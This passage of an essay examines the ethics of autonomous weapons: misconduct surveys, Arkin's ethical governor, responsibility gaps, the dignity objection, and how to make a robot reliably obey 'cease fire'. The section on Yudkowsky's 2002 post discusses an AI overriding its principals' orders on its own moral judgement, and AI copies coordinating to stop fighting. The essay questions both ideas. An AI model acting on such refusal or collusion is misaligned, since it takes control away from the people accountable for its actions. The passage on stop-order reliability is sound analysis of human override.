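| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% |

The survey also asked about attitudes, including to torture. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said troops who had such thoughts did not act on them and had not mistreated anyone. This is hard to reconcile with the 77 soldiers who admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant. The true number may be higher, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct even in anonymous surveys.

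The figures fit Arkin's diagnosis. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct rose with stress, and Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted misconduct. But a robot that feels no anger can still make honest mistakes about who is a fighter, and the survey measured only cruelty and indiscipline.

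Soldiers can also improve. In late 2007 and early 2008, officers in one brigade in Iraq led training discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about scenes from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 of the brigade's soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported destroying property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may have simply learned which answers to give. Even so, a fair test of Arkin's claim would compare robots with well-trained soldiers, not just with the average soldier of 2006. Sharkey and Suchman would rather spend the money on soldiers than on robots.

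### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech also designed software to make a robot obey the law. He named it the "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes a shot and the hardware that would fire it, and it works in five steps:

1. **Gather evidence.** The robot's perception software labels the target and gives a certainty for the label. The governor turns this and other data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
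2. **Check the certainty.** If it is below a threshold set for the mission, the robot holds fire.
3. **Check the prohibitions.** These come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If even one of them applies, the robot holds fire.
4. **Check the obligations.** At least one rule for the mission, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", has to require the attack. If none does, the robot holds fire.
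5. **Limit the harm.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination expected to do the least damage. If even that is too much for the importance of the target, the robot holds fire.

If λ is the certainty, τ the threshold, H the expected harm to civilians and civilian property, and *m* the military importance of the target, the robot may fire only when

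λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and H ≤ H_max(*m*)

where H_max(*m*) is the most harm allowed for a target of that importance. The prototype rated importance from 1 to 5. At level 1 it allowed no harm to civilians at all, and at level 5 it allowed even "high" harm. The researchers made up these limits for the demonstration.

The governor is itself a fixed programme, with rules that a lawyer could read and object to. An engineer could test its logic in the way described for simple robots. Arkin wants robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders, and the governor gives them a limited form of this ability. It can cancel a shot that something else has proposed, but it cannot start one. This is compatible with obeying an order to cease fire, which also only cancels shots.

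Arkin's team tested the prototype with a simulated drone carrying four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one published scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery lay inside a permitted zone, but the governor cancelled the shot because attacks near cultural property were prohibited. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor searched until it found a release point that spared both buildings, and allowed the bomb although the blast might kill people in the taxi.

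These simulated runs show that the software applied its rules as intended, but they did not test whether a real drone's camera could find the hospital. Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

Sharkey and Suchman also object to the way Arkin describes his software. His design includes a variable called "guilt", which rises each time a human reports a violation. When the variable passes a set limit, the robot stops firing. They compare this to a thermostat and suggest that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. Such a mechanism can be useful, but they worry that politicians who hear that a robot feels guilt will trust it with decisions it cannot make.

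Their more serious objection is that the fifth step handles only what they call the easy part of proportionality, calculating which bomb and aiming point will do the least damage. The hard part is deciding whether destroying the convoy is worth the lives of the people in the taxi. The prototype leaves that decision to people and looks up the answer in a table they filled in beforehand.

### The missing step is perception

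Unlike Singer's checklist, the governor's list of outcomes covers targets that have surrendered or been wounded. The robot treats them as non-combatants and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner. But the governor does not detect a surrender itself. Arkin openly assumes that perception software will supply that fact, along with the label and the certainty for every target. In a later paper, Arkin concedes that even humans find it hard to tell whether a target is legitimate in the fog of war, but expects robots to do better in future.

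The difficulty goes beyond blurred pictures. Sharkey and Suchman point out that the law defines a civilian negatively, as a person who is not a combatant, and gives no description that a programmer could turn into a test. The result also depends on who else is nearby. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of fighters and wrongly labels 5% of civilians as fighters. If a share *b* of the people it sees are fighters, the chance that a person labelled "fighter" really is one is

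0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*))

In a trench system where nine people in ten are fighters, the chance that someone labelled a fighter really is one is over 99%. In a town where one person in a hundred is a fighter, it is about 16%. Out of 10,000 people in the town, the classifier would correctly label 95 fighters and wrongly label 495 civilians as fighters. If the perception software reported 99% certainty because its makers had tested it on trenches, the governor would pass all 590 people to the next step.

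Better recognition would reduce errors, and recognition has improved a great deal. In 2013 Sharkey and Suchman expected robots to manage only limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within the next 50 years. By 2026 a computer that costs a few hundred dollars could apparently be trained to look for propane tanks. International Business Times reports that developers say drones with such computers can identify targets more precisely than a remote pilot under battlefield conditions. Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to have published figures on how often the drones attack the right target, so outsiders cannot check this claim. A propane tank is also easy to recognize, because it has a standard shape and stays in place, and the robot does not have to judge whether it is surrendering.

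Some scholars think the critics of autonomous weapons ask for too much. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers the objection that these weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, and concludes that modern ones, despite their real limitations, are a step towards less brutal war. This is plausible for weapons that attack submarines or radars far from any town, but showing it for weapons that attack people in a town would require evidence about error rates.

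### The X-45

The Pentagon once expected this technology to arrive much sooner. *Machines Are Filling In for Troops* (Dao and Revkin, 2002) described its plans for the X-45, a windowless aircraft about nine metres long that Boeing was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. It was to carry up to twelve 250-pound bombs and start attacking radars and anti-aircraft sites as early as 2007. At first it would request a human's permission to bomb, but by 2010 it was supposed to attack independently inside designated "kill boxes". The programme's director, Colonel Michael Leahy, said that if it detected a target that matched its memory, it would attack and inform humans afterwards.

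The X-45 was supposed to be choosing its own targets by 2010. It flew and dropped test bombs, but the Pentagon ended the programme in 2006 and the aircraft never entered service. The 2011 roadmap said that humans would keep control of decisions to use force "for the foreseeable future".

The military planners Dao and Revkin interviewed were more cautious about towns. They expected buildings and people to confuse machines there for years to come, and 24 years later the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall.

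## What ethical problems arise as the robot decides more for itself?

The planners of the X-45 wanted it to need human permission to bomb at first, and to attack on its own a few years later. Each such step moves a decision from a person to a machine, and the ethical problem it raises depends on which decision it is.

### From the operator to the minefield

A remote-controlled robot raises few new ethical problems. Sparrow says in an interview for Dabringer's book that the person operating such a robot does the killing and bears the responsibility. If a soldier had used SWORDS to shoot a prisoner, a court would have known to try the soldier.

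Software can influence the decision to fire even when a person makes it. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes research on displays that would show fighter pilots whether each nearby aircraft is probably a friend or an enemy. Suppose the software labels an airliner as an enemy, and a pilot with seconds to react shoots it down. The pilot made the final decision, but based it almost entirely on the label.

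Sparrow compares a robot that fires by fixed rules to a landmine. Nobody blames a mine for exploding, so the responsibility falls on the people who laid, ordered or designed it. Finding the right person may be difficult, as it is after any mistake in a large organisation. But with a simple robot, nobody has to ask whether the machine itself could be to blame.

Autonomy also makes some human decisions harder to notice. A soldier who lays a mine decides to kill whoever steps on it next, without knowing who that will be. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) takes the view that an attack by an autonomous weapon starts when a person activates it, because people can only judge the attack's lawfulness before that moment. The person must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The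 crew of a Phalanx on the open sea can do this, but a soldier who mines a path outside a village has to guess who will be using it months later.

In 2010 Sparrow doubted that armies would keep people in the loop, and called their promises to do so a "politically expedient fiction". He thought no country would want to fall behind rivals that had dropped the requirement. Fifteen years later, the ICRC reported that human operators still supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and could intervene. The Russian drones without antennas suggest this supervision may not last.

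### Distinction and proportionality

Once a machine selects targets, somebody or something has to apply the duty of distinction to each one, which can require judging a person's intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. The theft might look the same whatever his motive, but he keeps his protection from attack if he steals for personal gain, whereas if he steals to help the other side, he is taking part in the fighting and soldiers may attack him while he does so.

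Signals can also be ambiguous. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. Even an enemy tank is not always a lawful target. In the interview for Dabringer's book, Sparrow points out that the tank may have just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren.

Better evidence helps in all of these cases. A camera might show the bus, and an intelligence report might explain what the thief was doing. But proportionality remains difficult to judge even when everyone agrees on the facts.

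Suppose a robot finds an enemy command truck parked beside a house. It estimates a 40% chance that a family of five is at home. A strike would kill all five if they are there, so the expected harm is 0.4 × 5 = 2 deaths. Engineers can check such estimates against the results of real strikes. Destroying the truck would delay an enemy advance by about an hour, but the law does not specify how many deaths that delay would justify.

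A programmer would have to supply that missing number. If *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths and *A* is the military advantage on some scale, the rule might be to fire only if

*H* ≤ *kA*

where *k* is the number of deaths that the programmer accepts for each unit of advantage. No sensor can measure *k*, and no number of trials could show that it should be 2 rather than 0.5. Two conscientious officers with identical information might choose different values. This is why proportionality is a weighing and not a measurement.

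The value of *A* also depends on events far from the target. The ICRC discusses a group of loitering weapons that attack radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The commander may then judge each strike in light of the whole attack. Suppose aircraft can get through only if all five radars are out of action. Destroying the fifth is very valuable if the other four are already out of action, but nearly worthless if two of them have survived. A robot that has information only about its own target cannot distinguish between these cases.

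Human commanders have no formula for this either and often disagree, so a machine's answer might be no worse than an officer's. But an officer can explain the choice afterwards and be blamed for it. Arkin's governor keeps people responsible through its table of acceptable harm, but the table stays the same when the war changes. A limit that seemed reasonable one day may be far too high the next, if the enemy has begun to retreat and destroying the truck no longer achieves anything.

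### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap". According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), he argued that nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave, so in some situations no human can be held responsible for what it does. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The sensors worked and the orders were clear. The machine had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine made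 the decision.

Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies this as a minimum of respect, and that killing them when nobody can be held responsible is treating them like vermin. Their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

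The second premise is that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

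The third premise concerns the commanding officer, whom armies prefer to hold responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is held responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same approach may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unreliable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders only influence what it does. The more autonomous it is, the greater the risk of punishing officers for something they could not control.

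The only remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Sparrow considers docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that we took seriously. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which is the kind of loss armies want robots to prevent.

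Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because using them would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to answer for what they do.

The argument depends on a strong meaning of "autonomous". Blaming the officer seems unfair because the machine had its own reasons for bombing the prisoners, and Sparrow says explicitly that unpredictability alone is not enough to make it unfair. A classifier that mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle and a shell fired in a gusty wind are both unpredictable, but neither has aims of its own. In the 2010 interview, he said that no existing military robot came anywhere near the kind he had in mind. The drone in Zaporizhzhia does not seem to either, since people set its destination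 and type of target. His argument applies best to a future robot that can make plans its commanders never considered.

Simple weapons can leave a different gap in responsibility. Sparrow objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for the decision about who is killed. An investigator may find out who laid a mine that killed a child, but nobody decided to kill that child.

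### Can commanders answer for the risk?

Kevin Schieman, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, denies that there is a responsibility gap. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that a robot without moral understanding is a tool, however clever, and that soldiers and commanders have always shared responsibility for killing in war.

Schieman's main example is a human soldier, Private Steven Green. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Green and three other American soldiers left their post and raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi. Green also shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The Army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. On a form that asked about his interests, he wrote "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman argues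 that Green's superiors share the blame because they left him armed despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. A robot can't take any of the blame, so the people who sent it out must bear all of it.

However, Green's superiors had plenty of warning. Under the law of command responsibility, a commander's responsibility depends on whether they knew, or should have known, what subordinates were going to do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a system acting at machine speed may produce no sign of trouble before the harm, and concludes that this body of law deepens the gap.

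Statistics can give commanders some warning. If a robot fleet like the one described earlier averages one failure a day, its commander cannot predict which robot will fail but knows that some will. After a month of such failures, claiming that another was unforeseeable would be a poor excuse. The ICRC goes further and argues that using a weapon whose effects a commander cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain is like firing blind, and is already unlawful. On this view, the commander does wrong by launching the weapon, whatever it later does.

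This seems to me to be the right answer for most robots that armies could build soon.

It works less well for Sparrow's aircraft, which deliberately kills prisoners. The commander would be guilty only of carelessness, or of nothing if the aircraft had behaved perfectly in every trial.

An army could close the remaining gap in responsibility by imposing strict liability, which holds the commander responsible for the result even if he or she is not at fault. Sparrow said in 2010 that armies would have to do this if they ever used such machines, but doubted that it was fair. Normally, if an officer takes every feasible step to prevent a crime, the blame falls on the soldier who disobeyed, but with a robot there is nobody else to blame. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state responsible instead of an individual. A victim's family might then receive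 compensation, but nobody would go to prison.

Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes settling who is responsible before the robot is deployed. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) borrows from medicine, where patients can state in an advance care directive how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would set out what a weapon may do in situations that move too fast for them to follow or too slowly to hold their attention.

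Officers would first have to study the weapon in simulations and exercises. Engineers could slow down a simulated missile attack so that officers could consider each decision, or compress weeks of an underwater patrol into an afternoon. The officers would then choose which actions to authorise in a directive, without time pressure and with expert advice. After an incident, investigators could compare the weapon's behaviour with the directive.

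This would make it much harder for an officer to claim ignorance. But Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not explain behaviour nobody expected, and leaves open whether these weapons can be predictable enough. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander's directive mostly puts other people at risk.

### Does it matter who or what does the killing?

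Many people would object to letting a robot kill even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier and a named officer answered for everything it did. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) sets out what is usually called the dignity objection, which holds that it matters how a person is killed, as well as whether. If a machine in effect makes the decision, no human has considered that particular person and intended that death. The objection also covers enemy soldiers whom a human could lawfully shoot.

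Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that people become "zeros and ones" in the sights of a weapon that cannot consider whether there is another way out. In a November 2026 AFP interview, carried by Head Topics in *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel said that such weapons reduce human beings to data.

Better technology would not answer this objection, so *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* prefers it to the argument that robots cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument suggests that killing soldiers with robots is acceptable as long as civilians are safe. Simpler technology would not answer the objection either. The ICRC notes that people who lay landmines also remove themselves from the decision about whom to kill. A mine reduces a person to a weight, which is even less information than a camera collects.

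Kyle Bogosian, who served in an American field artillery unit, replies on the Effective Altruism Forum that the objection idealises soldiers. He says they learn to fight as a mechanical procedure. Infantry often fire at a position to keep the enemy's heads down, without aiming at anyone in particular. Soldiers memorise their rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm for when they may use deadly force.

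Bogosian's best example is artillery. An observer sees an enemy position and requests fire. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, then sends the angle to the guns, and the crews fire. No single person considers whether the killing is moral. Bogosian concludes that if killing by robot is wrong because no individual deliberates, killing by soldiers is not much better. He also argues that armies often blame mistakes on the commander whose procedures were wrong, and could blame an engineer in the same way.

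This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a human weighs every death in war, but it does not fully answer the ICRC. The observer has chosen a position that exists now, and everyone in the chain can speak up if something looks wrong, such as a school bus on the road beside the target. Several people therefore have a chance to deliberate, even if none of them does so for long.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) raises the more practical difficulty that violations of dignity would often be invisible. If an operator launched a missile at one trench and a classifier's match triggered an identical strike on another, the craters would look the same.

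The hardest question for supporters of the objection is how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold it. If attacks under human control would kill ten civilians and the same attacks by robots would kill six, insisting on human control would mean four more civilian deaths. The ICRC responds that nobody has produced evidence for such figures, and that they would vary from one situation to another. This answer is fair for now, but it would fail if somebody produced that evidence.

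The objection is weak against a ship's gun that shoots at missiles and strongest against weapons that target people, which the heads of the UN and the ICRC called a "moral red line" in August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, armies were not known to have used fully autonomous weapons against people by then. If mines count as autonomous weapons, however, armies have long used such weapons against people.

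### A robot that can refuse to fire

The last step is a robot whose software can withhold a shot that a person has ordered. Refusing to fire is much less dangerous than refusing to stop, because the gun doesn't fire.

The case for letting a robot refuse to attack is strongest when the robot is out of contact. The law requires people who carry out an attack to do everything feasible to cancel it if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can send the robot an order to cancel, so only its own software can prevent the attack.

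Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a child who walks into a building after someone has launched a weapon at it. For most of history, the weapon would have landed anyway, and people would have considered the death terrible but not immoral. It is hard to see why anyone would object to a weapon that could detect the child and turn away. Devitt also suggests that a drone that normally checks a target in several ways may have to withdraw if it loses contact and has only its own camera left.

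A commander can order this kind of refusal in advance. A robot told to "attack the building, but turn away if a child enters" is obeying its order when it turns away. Building a robot that can decide an order is wrong is much more ambitious. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan noticed a little girl herding goats around their position. She was reporting their location to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, although a robot programmed to attack every lawful target might have. To make the same choice, a robot would have to recognise that a lawful attack can still be wrong.

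The main argument against letting robots refuse orders is that they will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 orders to fire, of which 10 are unlawful. If it refuses 9 of those 10, but also 5% of the 990 lawful orders, about 50 of its roughly 59 refusals will be mistakes. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. Preventing nine crimes may justify 50 mistakes if each one only lets an enemy truck escape, but a ship's crew may die if its gun wrongly refuses to fire at an incoming missile.

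Enemies would also look for ways to cause refusals. If robots turned away from children, an enemy might keep children near its guns.

Another objection is that a robot that overrules its commander applies standards that come from the people who programmed or trained it. When it rejects a general's order, a company's engineers may in effect be overruling an officer who answers to an elected government. The engineers may be right, but nobody has given them the authority to judge the army's orders.

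Bogosian is less worried about this. He expects a machine that can reason about military rules and its own duties to be as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders as human soldiers are. That might happen, but only if the army wanted the machine to question such orders and left it able to do so.

### Yudkowsky's soldier of conscience

In *Military Friendly AI*, a post to an internet mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), an AI theorist at what was then called the Singularity Institute, considers what an army might do to such a machine. He asks whether it would be too dangerous to develop a "Friendly AI" for the military. By this he means a well-intentioned AI that can improve its own moral judgement as it grows more intelligent.

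He would have liked to conclude that military work would corrupt a young Friendly AI, but finds that his theory does not support this. Killing for what seem like good reasons might corrupt a human being, but he sees no reason why it should corrupt an AI with a very different kind of mind. If people of conscience can become soldiers, a young Friendly AI could advise commanders or even control a weapon without moral damage. Its researchers must be honest with it, though they may be mistaken about the war. If the war turns out to have been unjust, the AI should acknowledge the mistake once it matures and move on.

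Yudkowsky takes this further by imagining a researcher who tells the AI that the war is unjust, but asks it to fight anyway so that the funding continues and the AI can eventually save more lives than it took. A human who agreed to this would probably suffer for it afterwards. He thinks an AI might be alien enough not to. The researcher might have a moral breakdown, which would be a problem with the researcher and not with the AI.

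He does see a danger that the army might not let the AI grow up. He compares this with a commercial case in which his institute sells a small AI for targeting advertisements and a customer complains that it refuses to advertise cigarettes. The institute would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, because the refusal would suggest that the AI had found an error in its programmers' moral arguments. He would regard this as a milestone in the history of technology "*rather than a bug*".

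If a military project's AI refused to fight in a certain war, Yudkowsky suspects that the staff would first use their superior intelligence to argue it out of its refusal. If they used rationalisations, they could damage the parts of the AI that correct its mistakes. If the arguments failed and they altered the AI directly to make it comply, they would certainly ruin its moral development.

Yudkowsky traces this danger to commanders who do not see the difference between building a mind and building a tool. An army can sell copies of a tool to both sides in a war. He strongly suspects that if it did this with a Friendly AI and the two copies could communicate, at least one would stop fighting, because two such minds should not be able to keep disagreeing about which side is right. A Friendly AI could become a soldier who would rather die than fight for the wrong side, but it could not be a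 weapon. If no one could explain this to a general, he considers that a strong reason not to build such an AI with money meant for weapons. He adds that a company could make the same mistake, since its managers may also care more about something other than the AI's growth.

The post is a thought experiment about a machine nobody had built, and it assumes the hardest part, giving an AI good values and the ability to improve them, has already succeeded. Without that assumption, the advice to celebrate a refusal is risky. A robot might refuse to fight because it has understood that the war is unjust, because its training left it with a strange idea of justice, or because the enemy has deceived it. All three refusals could look the same to a commander. Yudkowsky's institute could tolerate being wrong about a cigarette advertisement, but an army in the middle of a battle usually can't wait to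 find out why a robot refused.

His warning about docile tools is still useful. An army that punishes every refusal in training will produce a robot that obeys even when it should refuse.

### Perfect obedience as a danger

An army might decide that it wants robots that always obey. The worry is then who gives the orders. A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse, desert or change sides. This protection is unreliable, since many tyrants have persuaded their armies to commit terrible crimes, but a dictator with obedient robots would not need to persuade soldiers at all.

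If holding a capital city takes 10,000 soldiers, a dictator needs most of them and their officers to cooperate. If 10,000 robots could do the same work with 300 people to repair, supply and programme them, the dictator would need the loyalty of only those 300, and could choose and pay them carefully. They could still refuse, but this check on the dictator's power would be much weaker. Remote control has a similar effect if one operator can run many robots.

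Obedience has advantages too. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes that nobody ordered, as Green did. A robot with no desires will not torture a prisoner out of boredom or anger. Replacing soldiers with obedient robots would probably reduce such crimes but also make it easier for leaders to order crimes. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the government.

Robots that can refuse orders would be a weaker check than they might appear. Ten thousand soldiers have different families, beliefs and fears, so some may refuse an order that others obey, whereas ten thousand robots running the same software are likely to respond in the same way. The whole army would refuse to fire on a crowd if the software is right, but may refuse to defend the country if it is wrong. A dictator who controls the software can also use a single update to remove the robots' ability to refuse, which is far easier than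 changing the minds of 10,000 people.

A fixed programme with readable rules does not by itself protect a crowd, because the robot will fire if those rules allow it, whoever gives the orders.

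## What does it take for a robot to obey "cease fire" every time?

Few people would object to a robot that always obeys an order to stop firing, even though an army of perfectly obedient robots is frightening if a dictator orders it to fire. For the robot to stop every time, somebody has to give the order, the robot has to accept it as genuine, and the gun has to stop in time. The army also has to decide what the order means, because soldiers use "cease fire" in at least three ways.

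### What the order means

On a firing range, "cease fire" means everybody stops shooting immediately. Between armies, a ceasefire is an agreement to stop fighting, for a few hours or for good. In American air defence, "cease fire" is an order not to fire at one particular target.

The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) lists two orders to stop. "Cease fire" tells a unit to stop the firing sequence against a particular target. The unit may keep tracking the target, and missiles already in flight may go on and hit it. Commanders normally use this order to keep two weapons from attacking the same aircraft. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, prevent missiles in flight from reaching the target. An officer who realises that the target is an airliner and shouts "cease fire" has given the wrong order, because a missile already in flight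 may still hit it.

The U.S. Army (2020) gives the same two definitions in its general manual on air and missile defence, and adds "engage hold" for the Patriot and THAAD missile systems. This prevents a system in automatic mode from attacking a particular target, but again lets missiles in flight continue. "Weapons hold", by contrast, is a standing status under which units may fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it. The wording may have changed since. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions an April 2023 edition of the joint publication that both manuals quote, and Zhang and Yu, in *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations*, compare the Army's 2020 manual with a 2025 edition.

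Whether "cease fire" applies to missiles already in flight matters most for loitering munitions, which may circle for hours before they attack. If their programmers copied the manual's definition literally, the order would stop munitions still on their launchers but let those already circling go on to attack.

A robot that may meet civilians needs the widest meaning of "cease fire", under which it must start no new attack, stop any attack in progress, and turn away or disable every munition that can still receive the order. The nearest American equivalent is "hold fire".

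### One voice is enough

Firing ranges have very different rules for starting fire than for stopping it. West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief*, which covers a range run for the US Military Academy, allows anyone who sees an unsafe act to call a cease-fire. The shooters then take their fingers off the trigger, put their weapons on safe and wait for instructions. Army machine-gun ranges have the same rule, and only the officer in charge can let firing resume.

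Suppose five people are on a range when a child wanders behind the targets, and each has a 50% chance of noticing. If only the officer in charge may stop the shooting, there is a 50% chance it stops. If anyone may stop it, the chance is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. But if each person also wrongly calls a halt in 2% of sessions, letting anyone stop the shooting raises the share of sessions with a false halt from 2% to nearly 10%. On a range, a false halt delays practice by a few minutes.

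A robot can follow the same principle with one rule:

fire only if (authorised) AND (lawful) AND NOT (stopped)

Three yes-or-no conditions make eight cases, and the robot may fire in only one of them. "Stopped" becomes true as soon as anyone entitled to order a cease-fire does so. A general's order to fire makes "authorised" true but doesn't change "stopped", so it cannot override a corporal's order to stop. The robot should also stay stopped until someone with the authority restarts it, even if the corporal's radio goes dead after the order.

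Stopping takes priority because holding fire by mistake usually does much less harm than firing by mistake. A soldier who wrongly holds fire can often fire a minute later, but killing a child cannot be undone.

### A ship under missile attack

This reasoning is weaker aboard a ship. Suppose a Phalanx is firing at an incoming missile seven seconds away when an officer mistakes the missile for a friendly helicopter and orders the gun to stop. Nobody may notice the mistake in time, and the crew may die because the gun obeyed.

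According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, although it may not extend to defending others. A crew under "weapons hold" may therefore still shoot at a missile heading for them.

A navy could program the same exception into the gun, so that it ignored orders to stop while the ship was under attack. But the gun's software would then have to determine whether the ship was under attack, and a mistake about this is one of the main reasons someone might need to stop the gun. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile because it flew like one, the gun would keep firing even after an officer recognised the aircraft and ordered a cease-fire.

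It seems better to make the gun obey and to make mistaken orders rarer. An order like "engage hold" applies to one target and leaves the weapon free to fire at the others. The officers who can give it are aboard the ship and may die if they are wrong, so they have a strong reason to be careful. A navy that follows this policy might still lose a ship to a mistaken order, and it should accept that risk openly.

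A ground robot with no soldiers nearby hardly needs an exception for self-defence. If it obeys a mistaken order to stop, the army may lose a machine.

### A false order from the enemy

Anyone may call a cease-fire on a firing range, where nobody gains much from a false one. In war, the enemy could use a false cease-fire to stop every robot on the other side. The right to call one therefore has to be limited to people on the robot's own side, and the robot needs a way to check that the caller is one of them.

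The usual way to check that an order is genuine is a digital signature. The commander's transmitter stores a secret key, which is a very long number, and uses it to compute a signature from the text of each order. The robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them, so an enemy who captures a robot and reads its memory still cannot forge an order. Each order also needs a serial number or a time. Otherwise the enemy could record a genuine "cease fire" on Monday and broadcast it again during Tuesday's attack.

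A robot that checks signatures will reject a genuine order to stop if it has the wrong key or a faulty clock. Rejecting any doubtful order to fire is the safe choice, but rejecting a doubtful order to stop may get people killed.

One compromise is to let an unsigned order stop the robot briefly, say for 20 seconds, while it asks for confirmation. An enemy could send another false order every 20 seconds, so the robot would have to start ignoring unsigned orders at some point, perhaps after the third. The enemy could then stop it for a minute at most. But a genuine commander with a broken key could also stop it for only a minute, which may or may not be long enough to move a family out of the way.

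An order to resume firing should get the strictest check, because an enemy who forged one could make an army's robots break its own ceasefire.

### From the officer to the gun

An order to cease fire has to pass through six links:

1. **Given.** Somebody notices that the robot should stop and gives the order.
2. **Authenticated.** The transmitter signs the order so that the robot can check it.
3. **Transmitted.** A radio or cable carries it to the robot.
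4. **Received.** The robot's receiver picks it out from the noise.
5. **Interpreted.** The software recognises it as an order to stop that applies to this robot.
6. **Executed.** The gun stops, or the munition turns away, before the point of no return, after which nobody can call off an attack that has begun.

Engineers cannot do much about the first link. A supervisor who has watched a robot make 500 correct decisions may stop checking the next one, which psychologists call automation bias. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation as saying that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little or no judgement. Such an operator is also unlikely to notice when a strike needs stopping.

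Suppose, however, that somebody gives the order promptly, and that each of the other five links works 99% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that they all work is

0.99^5 ≈ 0.951

About one order in 20 fails, although every link looks reliable when an engineer tests it alone. Reducing failures to one order in 1,000 would require each link to fail only about once in 5,000 times.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores weapons that attack computer systems from 0 to 1 on five aspects of human control. "Override" has the largest weight, 30%. A weapon scores 0 on override if nobody can abort its attack, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. A robot that can be stopped only by radio would score about 0.5. Averaging that score with the other four would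 hide the fact that the robot can't be stopped when the radio link fails.

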